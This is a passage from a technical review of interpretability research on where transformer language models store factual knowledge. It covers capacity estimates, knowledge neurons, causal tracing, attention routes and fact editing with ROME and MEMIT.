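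Since each of the $N$ questions has $N$ possible answers, the limit is about 0.72 bits per weight. This limit applies to very large matrices, and trained matrices of the sizes Giorlandino and colleagues tested stored somewhat more.

### From one matrix to a feed-forward layer

Nichani and colleagues show that the same idea works in a feed-forward layer. A layer with $m$ neurons can store a number of associations proportional to $md$, again apart from logarithmic factors, while using one neuron per fact would allow only $m$. When they trained small networks to store as many associations as possible, the number stored grew as the theory predicts.

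Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a simpler and more efficient construction. "Hebbian" refers to the idea that learning strengthens the connection between things that are active together, which is also how the outer-product memory works. They use a gated layer without a function like SiLU:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = B\,\phi(x), \qquad \phi(x) = (Ax) \odot (Gx), \qquad B = \sum_{j=1}^{N} u_j\, \phi(k_j)^\top$$

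The matrices $A$ and $G$ are random and contain no facts. They turn each question into a pattern of activity over all $m$ neurons, and $B$ is an outer-product memory that links these patterns to answers. With enough neurons, two questions interfere roughly in proportion to the square of their dot product, so a dot product of 0.03 shrinks to about 0.001. Each fact involves practically every neuron, so no neuron is specific to one fact.

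For random vectors, the right answer beats every competitor by a margin of at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{N \log N}{md}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The margin stays positive if $md$ grows in proportion to $N \log N$. The layer's parameter count is proportional to $md$, so it grows at the same rate. This is also the rate that the counting argument requires when there are as many possible answers as facts and each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. Garcia and colleagues therefore call the construction information-theoretically optimal.

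"Optimal" here describes only the rate of growth. Their most efficient version, which fits all three matrices to the facts, still needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent. The result also assumes exact parameters, and limited precision adds another logarithmic factor to the number of bits. If the vectors cluster, as they do in real language models, the layer needs even more parameters.

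The paper's title refers to a broader theorem that any feed-forward layer is equivalent to a Hebbian memory if its neurons' activations are suitably rescaled. Because the theorem applies to any feed-forward layer, it isn't evidence that these layers store facts, and neither is the key-value formula.

A positive margin also isn't enough inside a Transformer, because attention slightly distorts the question before it reaches the feed-forward layer. In one experiment, Garcia and colleagues put a trained feed-forward layer behind an attention layer that had to pick out the question from irrelevant tokens. The feed-forward layer answered every question correctly on its own, but the two layers together made mistakes until the margin was clearly above zero.

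### Why one estimate is two bits and another 3.6

These constructions show what weights could store. To measure how much trained models do store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of invented people. One such person, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. The attributes were random, so a model could learn them only by memorisation. Each person's attributes, not counting the name, contain 47.6 bits of information.

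They estimated the bits stored per parameter from the model's loss on the names and attributes, ignoring the rest of the text:

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 (N_0/e^{p_1}) + N \log_2 (S_0/e^{p_2})}{P}$$

$N$ is now the number of people, $N_0$ is the 160 million possible names, $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and $P$ is the number of parameters. $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's losses on a person's name and attributes. If the model predicts every attribute perfectly, $p_2$ is zero and each person's attributes add 47.6 bits. If its predictions are no better than chance, they add none. With a million people, the names add about 7 bits each, so a perfect model stores about 55 million bits.

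After seeing each fact 1,000 times, models from one million to 500 million parameters stored about two bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After seeing each fact 100 times, they stored about one bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The models could also use most of what they had stored. After training on questions and answers about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half.

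Two bits per parameter is close to a best case. With each useful biography repeated 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training text described other people who rarely appeared more than once. Marking the useful biographies with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, from data with no meaning at all. They trained small GPT-2-style models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A string therefore contains $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. They measured how much shorter a description of the data becomes with the model's help:

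$$\mathrm{mem} = 704\,N - \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(x_n)$$

where $N$ is the number of strings and $p(x_n)$ is the probability the model gives to string $n$. As they added strings, the total rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of roughly 36,000 complete strings. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

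Both studies calculate bits from the model's loss, but Morris and colleagues count every token of a random string, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn the sentences around the facts and recognise the same fact in different wordings, which takes up parameters without adding to their total.

The amount of repetition also differed. Morris and colleagues trained each model on about two billion strings, counting repeats, so each string in a set of 100,000 appeared about 20,000 times. By the end of training, one model had memorised only about 80% of its usual total with four million strings (roughly 500 repetitions each) and about 55% with eight million (roughly 250 each). Repetition probably explains part of the gap, though neither study tested how much.

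*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 3.6 as a refinement of the older figure and takes two to four bits per parameter as the range. But the two figures come from different kinds of data, and measured capacity varies with the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. The biographies are the closest match for estimating how many facts a language model can hold, although invented people with random attributes are still far from ordinary text.

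### Attention can store facts too

The parameter counts for all these trained models include their attention layers. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed every feed-forward layer, the models still stored about two bits per remaining parameter after 1,000 repetitions. They held less in total because they were smaller, but their attention layers could evidently store facts. After 100 repetitions, removing the feed-forward layers lowered the number of bits stored per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5, so these layers may help a model learn facts faster.

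Nichani and colleagues show how either the attention heads or the feed-forward layer could store facts. In their task, a subject and a relation, such as "Canada" and "capital", appear among irrelevant tokens, and a one-layer Transformer has to produce the answer. In one design, the value and output matrices of the attention heads store the facts. They turn "Canada" into a sum of all the stored answers about Canada, including Ottawa and the Canadian dollar, and "capital" into a sum of all the capitals. Ottawa is the only answer in both sums, so it gets the highest score. In the other design, attention only copies "Canada" and "capital" to the last position, and the feed-forward layer turns their sum into "Ottawa".

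Either design can store a number of facts proportional to the number of parameters in the part that serves as the memory, apart from logarithmic factors. The attention-only design also needs vectors with at least about as many dimensions as a relation has possible answers, which would be a serious limitation for a relation like birthplace that has many possible answers.

Trained models could also trade feed-forward parameters for attention parameters. On a set of 1,024 facts, models with fewer feed-forward parameters and more attention parameters still reached nearly perfect accuracy, as long as they had enough attention to find the subject and the relation. The number of facts a model could store grew with its *total* number of parameters, which suggests that it can store facts in its attention and feed-forward layers at once.

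Garcia and colleagues had to work around this flexibility. They wanted a Transformer to look up facts in a feed-forward layer they had prepared, and they tested whether it did by swapping in a layer with different facts. To make it rely on the prepared layer, they added two restrictions that an ordinary Transformer doesn't have. They removed the residual connection around attention and fixed the value and output matrices so that attention couldn't easily memorise the facts.

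Capacity results show that feed-forward layers can store facts efficiently, but they can't show where a trained model stores a particular fact. Two models with the same number of parameters could store the same facts, one mostly in attention and the other mostly in feed-forward layers, and both would have the same bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer from models that were storing nearly as much knowledge as they could hold. The share of knowledge lost was much larger than the layer's share of the model, and they concluded that facts are spread across layers in a complex way. They describe this experiment only briefly, and the loss may also have occurred because the last layer helps read out facts stored in earlier layers.

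## How was the recall of a fact traced through the network?

To find out where a particular fact comes from, researchers have to examine a model while it recalls that fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should continue with "Seattle", and suppose that "Needle" is a single token. At "Needle", a left-to-right model has processed the subject's full name, but not the words that show whether the text is about the city, the height or the architect. By "of", the prompt has specified the city, but information about the Space Needle can reach that position only through attention. The model has to retrieve "Seattle" somewhere between the first layer at "Needle" and the last layer at "of".

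### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single feed-forward neurons that express a fact. They used BERT-base, which fills in blanks, so the prompt has a mask symbol where the answer belongs. They scored the neurons at that position with

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

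where $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(\alpha \bar w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the activation is only a fraction $\alpha$ of that. In practice, the method raises the activation from zero to normal in 20 steps and averages the gradients along the way.

If only one neuron changes, as in the formula, the integral equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, which is how much the answer's probability would drop if the neuron's activation were set to zero. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.34 without the neuron, the neuron's score is 0.06.

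A neuron could also score high because it responds to the wording of the prompt, so Dai and colleagues used about nine paraphrases of each fact. For each paraphrase, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those shared by most of the paraphrases. The required share started at 70%, and they adjusted it for each relation until facts had between two and five neurons on average. The final average was 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, mostly in BERT's top layers. Because this small number results largely from the procedure, it shouldn't be taken as evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts.

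The researchers then changed the activations of these neurons for 27,738 facts. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. As a control, they selected neurons in the same way but scored them by activation alone. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.3%.

The first of these results is less impressive than it looks, because the score already favours neurons whose suppression makes the correct answer less probable. Doubling the activations is a fairer test, since the score uses no activations above the normal level. The effects are also moderate. A 29% loss would lower the probability of "Seattle" from 0.40 to about 0.28, and it might well still be BERT's first choice.

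It is also unclear how specific the neurons are. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Perhaps a quarter or more of the neurons found for the Space Needle would therefore also be found for another landmark, and these may represent something like "a city comes next".

Dai and colleagues also collected web texts to see what activates the neurons. Average activation was 0.485 on texts that mention both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on texts that mention only the subject. The two neurons for Dublin as the capital of Ireland were very active on a sentence that calls Dublin the country's "capital and largest city" and barely active on one that only invites the reader to enjoy Dublin. So they respond to the relation and not just the two names, although a neuron for capitals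 in general would respond the same way.

In a small trial, the researchers rewrote the memory values of about four knowledge neurons per fact, subtracting the old answer's embedding and adding eight times the new one's. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34% of cases, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons. But the term "knowledge neuron" may be too strong, since the same kind of search also finds neurons for grammar, as *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) discusses.

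### Corrupting the subject and restoring one state

Dai and colleagues looked only at the position of the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every position and layer of GPT-2 XL, a left-to-right model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally, and the researchers save every internal state. Over 1,000 facts that the model knows, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0%.
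2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The model can still read "is in the city of", but it can barely tell what the subject is. The average probability falls to 8.5%.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved state, for example the one at "Needle" after layer 15. Everything after that point runs as usual.

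The indirect effect of a state is the probability it wins back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Repeating the third run for each layer and token gives a map of the states that matter. In the last layers, the state at the last token of the prompt stood out, as it had to, because the model computes its answer from there. The map also showed something new, which was that states at the last token of the subject matter in the middle layers.

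Meng and colleagues then restored only what the feed-forward layers had added to the residual stream, or only what the attention layers had added. The table shows the peak average gains, out of a possible 18.6 percentage points. Layer numbers start at zero.

| Restored | Token | Layer | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole state | Last of subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten feed-forward outputs | Last of subject | around 17 | 6.6 |
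| Ten attention outputs | Last of subject | | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of prompt | around 32 | 8.0 |

Restoring one state at "Needle" can thus recover nearly half of what the noise destroyed. Feed-forward layers contribute about four times as much as attention at that token, while attention is more important at the end of the prompt.

To check the role of the feed-forward layers, the researchers restored a state at the last subject token but held that token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring one in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead caused no similar loss. The feed-forward layers in the middle evidently have to process a clean early state before it can have much effect.

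From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers take in an encoding of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They found a similar pattern in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

Some cases differ from the averages. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and for "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows". In both cases the first word is enough to identify the company, so the model does not need the last one.

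### Noise, windows and other models

Restoring a single feed-forward output had a negligible effect, so the table reports windows of ten layers. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the effects of restoring the same layers together. The peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times higher when the layers were restored together, and the peak for single layers was fairly weak. Several layers may be doing a job that none could do alone, or a window may simply keep corrupted information from getting back in. Either way, the result describes a stretch of layers and gives little reason to pick out layer 17.

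The use of noise affects the result more. When Zhang and Nanda instead swapped the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", in 145 pairs of prompts, the clear peak near layer 16 almost disappeared. Across different window sizes, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping did.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states unlike any it had in training. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads normally put a weight of 0.58 on the correct name, Mary. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names, the heads still behaved this way and attended to the other name. With noise, the heads divided their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping wherever possible,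 though they don't call the results from noise illusory. Researchers still use noise. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) follows the original method, including its noise level of three standard deviations.

The choice of measure also affects how important the last subject token appears. When Zhang and Nanda used noise and measured probability, restoring feed-forward layers at the last subject token had 1.74 times the total effect of restoring them at the tokens in the middle of the subject. When they measured the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, the ratio was 0.77.

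Another limitation is that restoring a state shows whether that state is sufficient to recover the fact, but not whether it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that tests for sufficiency and necessity can give very different results.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, the effect of restoring layers peaked in the early feed-forward layers, as in earlier work. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers at the last subject token had the larger effect, but holding those layers at their corrupted values did little harm. Choe and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the two tests to the second one not suppressing attention properly. When they then set the outputs of five layers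 at a time to zero, the results again pointed to attention. They concluded that Qwen models store facts in early attention layers.

Early attention may instead be needed to bring the parts of a name together, since neither "Space" nor "Needle" identifies the landmark on its own. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) suggests this as the reason for a similar early attention effect in GPT-J. An early attention layer could then be essential for recognising the subject without containing any facts about it. Choe and colleagues' experiments don't rule this out for Qwen. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that feed-forward and attention layers were both active at the subject and at the end in every language model it tested, so recall doesn't divide neatly into feed-forward layers at the subject and attention at the end.

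### Three steps from subject to answer

Causal tracing finds states that can restore an answer, but it doesn't track how information moves between tokens. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tracked this movement by blocking attention. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

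They stopped "of" from attending to "Needle" in a given layer by masking it, just as a left-to-right model masks later tokens. The information could still get through in a neighbouring layer, so they blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Blocking attention from the prompt's last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, such as "is in the city", lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect coming from earlier layers. The last token thus seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject later. Further blocking in GPT-2 XL showed that the information about the subject comes mostly from the subject's last token.

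Part of this effect is unrelated to factual recall. GPT models attend heavily to the first token of any text, and blocking that token impairs prediction whatever it is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, blocking the subject lowered the prediction's probability by up to 40% instead of 60%, but the order of the two steps stayed the same.

The subject's last token passes through many layers before the upper layers use it. To see what information it accumulates, the researchers projected its state onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They counted how many of these appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "comics" and "Stark". The share of such related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%, whereas the average embedding of the subject's tokens gave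 only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J. This measures how closely words are related to the subject, which is a looser standard than whether the model has the fact, since both "Seattle" and "elevator" would count for the Space Needle.

Most of this enrichment came from feed-forward layers. Cancelling ten early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers cut it by less than 30%. The lower feed-forward layers mattered most here, whereas Meng and colleagues had emphasised the middle ones.

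In the last step, the model picks one answer from everything it has gathered about the subject. Geva and colleagues projected the output of each attention layer at the last token onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token matched the model's final answer. They call such a match an extraction. In GPT-2 XL, extraction happened in at least one attention layer for 68% of prompts and in at least one feed-forward layer for 31%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention-layer rate to 30%, and blocking attention to the other words lowered it to 32%, so the model needs both.

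The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state when attention extracted it, so attention does more than copy a finished answer. Information about the relation, already present at "of", has to make attention select the city rather than the height.

Extraction in the upper layers also depends on what the lower layers add to the subject during enrichment. The researchers replaced the subject's states with versions from early layers, so that attention in the upper layers read "Needle" as it was before most of the feed-forward layers had processed it. This cut the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same to the other words had a weaker effect, which suggests that their states are ready in much earlier layers.

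The study also unexpectedly found facts in the attention heads. Multiplying a head's value and output matrices, and projecting both sides onto the vocabulary, gives a table of which tokens the head turns into which. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, some head's table linked a token of the subject to the answer among its ten strongest entries, such as "iPod" to "Apple". This can work for a name that is recognisable from one token. It presumably wouldn't work for "Needle", which the model can't connect to Seattle until it has combined it with "Space".

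### Several contributions to one answer

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes much the same sequence as the field's canonical picture, along with later refinements. One of these comes from Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*. They studied Pythia-2.8b on 106 prompts with ten relations, including "is in the city of", and asked how much each component adds to the answer's score. They also split each attention head's contribution by the token it attends to. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the amount that head $h$ at the last position $i$ adds to the score of token $w$ by attending to token $j$ is

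$$c^{h}_{j}(w) = e_w \cdot \big(\alpha^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_j\, W^{h}_O\big)$$

where $W^h_O$ is the head's output matrix and $e_w$ is the row of the unembedding for $w$.

The tracing revealed three types of attention head. Subject heads read mainly from the subject and raise the scores of things connected with it. Relation heads read mainly from the words of the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right kind, such as cities, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both. The feed-forward layers at the last token behave rather like relation heads, raising the scores of many suitable answers without favouring the correct one.

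"Seattle" can get the highest score because subject heads and relation heads both raise its score, as in the attention-only memory that Nichani and colleagues designed. Chughtai and colleagues call recall additive when several components independently raise the right answer's score, differ in which other answers they raise, and together favour the right answer even if none of them ranks it first.

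The model's runner-up answers fit this account. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", it ranked "Italy" first, followed by "Albania", a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and "Rome", which is connected to it but isn't a country. Some subject heads also had the same effect regardless of the question, raising the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the answer should have been a country.

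This changes the third of Geva and colleagues' steps. Part of the model's work is more like listing things about the Space Needle, listing cities, and finding where the lists overlap than like looking up the Space Needle's city. The study measures only direct effects on the final score, so it misses whatever a component does through later layers, and it doesn't establish how much each mechanism matters. The line between the types of head is somewhat arbitrary, since a subject head is defined as one that gets ten times as much from the subject as from the relation. The researchers saw the same three types in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models.

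Newer models also seem to combine separate routes. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, on prompts about facts that change over time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Recall suffered when attention to the year was blocked from the subject in the early to middle layers, and when it was blocked from the last token in the middle layers onward.

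They also copied the state at the last subject token from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. Copying from 2010 into 2020, for instance, should raise the score of "Real Madrid" and lower that of "Juventus". Scores typically changed this way, while those of the player's other clubs hardly changed. A general signal for the year, estimated from other subjects, produced at most about a quarter of the effect. So what the model adds at "Ronaldo" already depends on the year given earlier in the prompt, and is more than a fixed list of associations.

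On the second route, the last token receives the year directly, and upper feed-forward layers use it to raise the score of the right club over other football clubs. This is more than Chughtai and colleagues saw such layers do in Pythia. The difference could come from the models or from the task, because this selection can only be seen when a prompt has competing answers for one subject.

### Does the last feed-forward layer recall anything?

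Balogh (2026) argues in *Darkness Visible* that the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small mostly controls how much to adjust an existing prediction. Balogh could describe the roles of 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons. Some promote common words like "the" and "and", others suppress unsuitable candidates, and seven are active when the text is predictable. The layer raises the probability of the true next token by 0.19 on average when none of those seven is active, and lowers it by 0.02 when all of them are.

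Balogh then tested whether the other roughly 3,040 neurons supply facts. On 160 factual prompts, their combined output ranked the answer among its top ten tokens only 18 times. It succeeded with near-automatic completions like "300,000 km per second" and failed on all 15 prompts about capitals, ranking "Paris" 6,092nd for France.

Balogh's results more directly challenge the idea of knowledge neurons. Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to this layer with 20 prompts. The method identified many of the same neurons for nearly every fact, and on average 7 of the top 20 belonged to the group of 27. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that such neurons control routing and don't store facts.

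That seems a fair reading of this layer, but it doesn't overturn the results from BERT, where facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons and silencing those neurons lowered the probability of the answer. Balogh took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt, whereas Dai and colleagues kept about four that were common to several paraphrases, to remove neurons with other functions. The rise of 8 points is also strange, since neurons should score highly because they *help* the answer. Perhaps the ranking included strong negative scores, or silencing 20 neurons together has a different effect from silencing one. Balogh's work doesn't settle whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts.

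The conflict with the middle-layer evidence is smaller still, because the experiments examined different layers and token positions. Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues found feed-forward layers decisive at "Needle", in the lower and middle layers. Balogh studied the last layer, which can affect the answer only at "of", after attention has finished. Balogh similarly argues that middle layers promote an answer that isn't yet strong, while the last layer receives a nearly complete prediction. No earlier layer of GPT-2 Small had a comparable group of neurons.

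Balogh also says that knowledge reaches the last layer through attention. That is probably right, but attention may only be moving information that feed-forward layers added at the subject's position many layers earlier. The study covers one layer of a small model, so it doesn't show what upper feed-forward layers do in general. The results of Niwa and colleagues suggest that in larger models some of these layers help choose between specific answers.

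### Decisive is not the same as stored

Tracing shows where information becomes decisive for the answer to a particular prompt. For the Space Needle prompt, this probably happens first at the subject's last token, in the lower and middle layers, and then at the end of the prompt, where attention brings in the information needed for the answer. The evidence for this route is fairly strong, since blocking attention and replacing the subject's states both support it without using noise. The evidence that the effect peaks narrowly in particular layers is much weaker.

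None of this identifies the weights that link the Space Needle to Seattle. The state at layer 15 contains everything that the layers below have added, so restoring it can't show which layer supplied the city. Restoring only a feed-forward layer's own output narrows the search but leaves the same problem. Suppose layer 5 looks up Seattle and adds a weak signal that layer 15 amplifies. Restoring layer 15's output would bring back the answer, even though the association is stored in layer 5's weights.

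A trace can also miss weights that store the fact, because redundancy can hide a layer's importance as it hides an attention head's. All these experiments intervene on activations, which exist only while the model processes a prompt, but a stored fact has to be in the weights. Meng and colleagues recognised this limitation and went on to change the weights of a single feed-forward layer.

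## Does editing a fact show where it was stored?

If a middle feed-forward layer stores the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, changing that layer's weights should change the link. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one matrix in one feed-forward layer to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, for example. The edits worked, and Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how the edit works and what happens when researchers make the same edit in another layer.

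### Rewriting one entry of a linear memory

ROME changes only the second matrix of the feed-forward layer, $W$, which turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a linear memory, like the single-matrix memories in the capacity studies, so multiplying it by a key $k$ gives the value $Wk$. The key is the whole list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the layer's full output there, so they differ from the memory keys and memory values of single neurons.

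An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key. The researchers run the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "Space Needle", and average the activations at "Needle".
2. Find the new value. Gradient descent searches for an output $v^*$ at "Needle" that makes the model answer "Paris" when asked for the city. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the subject as a tower.
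3. Change $W$ so that the key returns $v^*$, while disturbing what other keys return as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

$C$ is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean), which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ turns the fraction into $v^* - Wk$, so $W'k = v^*$, as required. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a column vector times a row vector.

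Suppose $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, the key is $k = (1,0)$ and the new value is $v^* = (0,1)$. The old output is $(1,0)$, so the edit has to add $(-1,1)$, and the new matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$. The key $(0,1)$ is at a right angle to the edited key and still returns $(0,1)$. But the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which used to return itself, now returns $(0, 1.4)$, because it overlaps with the edited key by 0.6 and so receives 60% of the change. If another Seattle landmark has a key like this, the edit will push its output towards Paris too.

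The matrix $C$ shifts the edit's side effects from directions that many keys share to rarer ones. Suppose that $k = (1,1)$ and that ordinary text produces much larger activations in the first entry than in the second, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The key $(1,0)$ then receives 20% of the change and $(0,1)$ receives 80%. If $C$ were the identity matrix, each would receive half.

The key also contains no information about the question, because the model computes it at "Needle", before it reads "is in the city of". The layer uses the same key for every question about the Space Needle, so the new value has to supply Paris and keep everything else the layer used to supply about the Space Needle. Whether it does depends on the search for $v^*$, since the formula doesn't guarantee it.

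### How well a single edit works

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, judge edits by four criteria. Each is the accuracy of the edited model $f'$ on a different set $S$ of prompts $x$ with required answers $y$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{1}\,[f'(x) = y]$$

The bracket counts 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise. For an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the criteria could look like this:

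| Criterion | Prompts in the set | Example | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited statement | The Space Needle is in the city of | Paris |
| Generality | Rewordings | You can find the Space Needle in | Paris |
| Locality | Unrelated facts | Pike Place Market is in the city of | Whatever the model said before |
| Portability | Consequences of the new fact | The country where the Space Needle stands is | France |

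Meng and colleagues tested versions of reliability, generality and locality on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. For reliability and generality, they counted how often the new answer became more probable than the true one, first for the edited statement and then for its rewordings. For locality, they counted how often the true answer remained more probable than the new one for neighbours, which are similar subjects with the same true answer.

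| Model | Method | Edited statement (%) | Rewordings (%) | Neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME almost always changes the answer, and the change usually carries over to rewordings of the question. It lowers the score on neighbouring facts by only 3 to 4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer changes the answer just as reliably, but it also makes the model get many neighbouring facts wrong. Editing knowledge neurons with Dai and colleagues' method has little effect in GPT-2 XL.

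The edits also affect longer text, where the model does more than repeat one sentence. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy and astrophysics.

To check the link between tracing and editing, Meng and colleagues repeated the edits at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects were strongest. The researchers concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts, but their hypothesis about location was loose, since they conjectured that any one of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well.

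### Thousands of edits

ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced a successor, MEMIT, that inserts many at once. It stacks the new keys as the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the changes they need as the columns of $R$, and computes

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ represents the keys already in use. MEMIT doesn't insist that each new key return exactly its new value. It balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. In the small example above, with $C_0$ as the identity, the key $(1,0)$ would return $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway between the old value and the new one. In practice a setting controls how heavily the old keys count.

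MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8, counting from zero. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J rated the new answer more likely than the original on 98.9% of the edited statements and 88.6% of the rewordings. The share of neighbouring statements on which it still rated the correct answer more likely fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME's scores began to decline at around 32 edits, and after 10,000 edits in a row they were about 50% on all three measures, no better than choosing between the two answers at random.

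MEMIT's success depends on making the edits together. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. The model got steadily worse on neighbouring facts and gradually lost earlier edits before it collapsed. In *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), ROME and MEMIT retained almost none of the edits made in sequence. GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged and keeps edits in a separate store, retained over 90%.

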